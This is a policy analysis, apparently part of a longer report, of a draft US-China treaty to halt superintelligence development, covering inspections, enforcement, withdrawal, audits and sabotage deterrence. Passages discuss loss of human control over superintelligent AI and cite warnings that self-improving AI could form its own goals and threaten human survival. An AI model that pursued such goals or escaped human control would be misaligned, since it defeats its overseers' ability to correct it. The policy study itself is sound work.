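States could also request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, up to 20 times a year in any one country. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote against it. An AI treaty would be stronger with the same rule, although vetoing an inspection would at least make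 the other government suspicious.

| Task | What governments could do now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Find large data centres | Use satellites, electricity data and sales records | Little |
| Find small or smuggled clusters | Investigate sellers, buy chips back, reward reports | Confidence that none remain |
| Track new chips | Put inspectors in a few factories | Consent from China and from chipmakers |
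| Tell training from use | Put inspectors on site, limit connections, switch chips off | Secure remote monitoring |
| Enforce the research ban | Interview staff and protect whistleblowers | A way to find a few people working on ordinary computers |

Scholefield and colleagues reach a similar ranking in their review, with customs and financial records as the most feasible method, followed by remote sensing, inspections and devices built into chips. The methods that are ready can therefore show where most chips are, but proving what the chips do still requires people on site.

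### Enforcement and withdrawal

Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of these countries worked towards superintelligence anyway, the parties could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could hack, seize or bomb the data centres involved. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review each attack afterwards.

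The legal objection to the middle powers' plan also applies to this treaty, because its members cannot sign away the rights of states outside it. But most of those states would take the threat much more seriously if the United States and China both backed it.

The United States and China could not easily enforce the treaty against each other. Both have nuclear weapons, and a council that decides by consensus could not find either country in breach without that country's vote. Their compliance would have to depend on verification and on each government's fear of losing control of its own AI.

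A party could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. It would still face the threat of attack after leaving.

A government that left the treaty to race towards superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and cite North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest negotiators could add stronger safeguards, such as switches that let each side permanently disable the other's chips. Military leaders in both countries would probably refuse, because a hacker might find the switch and use it.

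### How much time a halt would buy

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Both figures date from 2025 and measure the time needed to reach the best existing models. Superintelligence would take longer, though nobody knows how much. The second figure might also be too low if the two governments cut off the supply of advanced chips, because a developer in a third country would struggle to replace them. Even so, a halt by one country would barely allow time for a long round of safety research, so the draft needs both governments to join from the start and nearly all other countries to join soon after.

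The researchers admit that the political will for this does not exist, and they propose to build up to it:

1. The two governments declare that they will not use AI for certain purposes, such as attacks on power grids, and start tracking chips at home.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems each year, and announce large training runs in advance.
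3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full treaty takes effect, and other countries join.

In two further stages, the world would solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then build it. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 belongs to the second stage. Neither government has announced anything like the yearly reports or the notices of training runs, which would be a better sign that they were moving towards limits.

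### Audits or a slower pace instead of a ban

In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional treaty that would let companies keep building larger models as long as they passed audits. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and examine each model above it at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause. Ideally, the rules would also cover military models. The researchers say the treaty would need both the United States and China.

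This would be easier to sign than a ban, because a government gives up nothing until a model fails. But it would work only if the tests are reliable. If a model refuses 200 requests to help design a dangerous virus, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model is safe enough, yet they require a pause only once the institutes decide that it is not. They also don't say what happens if the American institute approves a model and the Chinese one objects.

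Counting operations leaves less room for dispute but measures danger more crudely. Negotiators could combine the two approaches by setting a compute limit and letting the institutes raise it when developers produce good evidence of safety.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators and a coordinated pace of AI development. These measures are less demanding than either treaty, and companies could start on them without waiting for any government. But a company can withdraw a promise to admit evaluators, and American competitors that agreed to slow down together might face antitrust questions. Including Chinese developers would still require something like a treaty.

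MIRI's supporters would object that a slower race leads to the same outcome, which is true if nobody learns to control superintelligence in the extra time. But Scher and colleagues themselves accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, although they don't think anyone can count on it being enough. If they are right, a measure that gives the world two or three more years is still worth having.

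### Secrets and cheating

Under the draft, a developer planning a medium-sized training run would have to show inspectors all its code and data. To limit leaks, inspectors would work on site, could not take storage devices away, and would leave a record of what they opened. Secret military sites could rely more on automated checks and admit foreign inspectors less often.

These protections have gaps. The technical body would have to pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments, so both could obtain a French company's methods. Checks would also be lighter at military sites, where a rival is most likely to suspect cheating. Stolen methods would be less useful while large training runs were illegal, but they would become valuable as soon as the treaty collapsed.

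A big secret project would need many chips, a lot of electricity and probably hundreds of people, any of whom might report it. Scher and colleagues are less confident that a few researchers working on a new approach with common hardware would be detected. They also describe a harder problem that could arise years into the treaty, if a government came to suspect a hidden project elsewhere. It would have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence first.

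### The American lead

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that on 20 November 2026 Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said "we must stay ahead" and President Trump said "whoever wins SI wins".

The United States would lose the chance to move further ahead, but that loss might be smaller than it sounds. American companies could go on selling access to their existing models, and no Chinese company could legally train a new one of the same size. The United States would also still have far more chips than China for running models.

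For the same reason, China might be the harder government to persuade. A freeze would keep its companies in second place. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports former US security official Chris McGuire's view that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that believes this would want something in return for stopping, such as access to the best American models or an end to chip controls. The draft gives parties access to chips under supervision, which would partly meet the second demand.

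As in the earlier example of two rivals, such bargains matter only if both governments fear losing control of what they build.

### Power in the hands of two governments

The draft treaty would create a system for tracking chips, questioning scientists and restricting what they may publish. An authoritarian government could use this system against its critics, and a democratic government might be tempted to do the same.

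Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. They argue that if a private company built superintelligence and kept control of it, one to ten people might hold more power than any government has ever had. They also suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and checks by several countries. Their reply is convincing if superintelligence is likely within a few years. It is weaker if superintelligence is 50 years away, because people would live under the controls for decades and get little protection from them.

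Other countries have a separate complaint. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, objects that even the existing incident channel leaves everyone else out. MIRI's draft would go much further, because the United States and China could amend the treaty by agreement between themselves and bind all the other parties. A university in Bangalore that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need signatures from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

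India, which has refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because of unequal treatment, might well object to that. The council could admit more members. Seats for India and the EU would make the treaty easier to accept, but each new member would also have a veto.

### Threatening sabotage instead

Some researchers think a treaty is unnecessary because rivals can stop each other by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect any state that makes a bid for dominance through AI to face sabotage from its rivals. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacks could escalate in steps:

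1. Spies read a developer's messages and learn what it is building.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles hit the data centre.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists and needs no long negotiations. They also reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armies want the abilities that would trigger a pause, and that each side would continue in secret if nobody could verify the other's restraint.

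That objection is fair against a promise without inspections, but weaker against MIRI's draft, which consists largely of inspections and permits the same kinds of attack as a last resort. The two plans are more similar than they seem, since Hendrycks and colleagues also want rivals to open their data centres to some inspection.

Without a treaty, states that rely on deterrence have no agreed line that AI projects must not cross. A government has to guess from intelligence reports whether its rival is building a better chatbot or something that could overpower it. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival has a dangerous project. If spies detect such a project 90% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none, only about one alarm in three would be correct. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a nuclear-armed state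 over a harmless project.

Inspections would reduce the false alarms, and with a limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP, each side would know in advance what the other would not tolerate. Sabotage also works poorly against a better algorithm, which a developer can copy to another site in minutes. The threat of sabotage may still make a treaty more likely, because a government that expects its largest project to fail has less to lose by agreeing to stop.

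### Support for a ban

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superhuman AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. In it, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The survey shows wide unease about superintelligence, but it provides little evidence about support for this treaty because it included no question on whether people would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

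Scher and colleagues note in the 2026 version of their paper that tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more.

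A few politicians have taken up the idea. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She was responding to Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and now runs AI at Meta. Wang had written on 22 November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly smarter system.

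The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that month that rapidly self-improving AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* that the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to train itself.

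Trump has also moved a little. After meeting Xi in November, he said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he ruled out any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would almost certainly do that, because investors value AI companies largely for the models they have yet to build. The ban would probably also need either approval from two-thirds of the Senate or a new law.

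A ban before the next presidential term begins in January 2029 therefore looks very unlikely. That may be too late for MIRI. Scher and colleagues want the halt in place before AI can automate AI research, and the independent forecasts they cite put the most likely date for that between 2028 and 2033. MIRI answers that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss. Governments could prepare by counting chips and testing inspection methods now, which would also be useful for a much weaker agreement.
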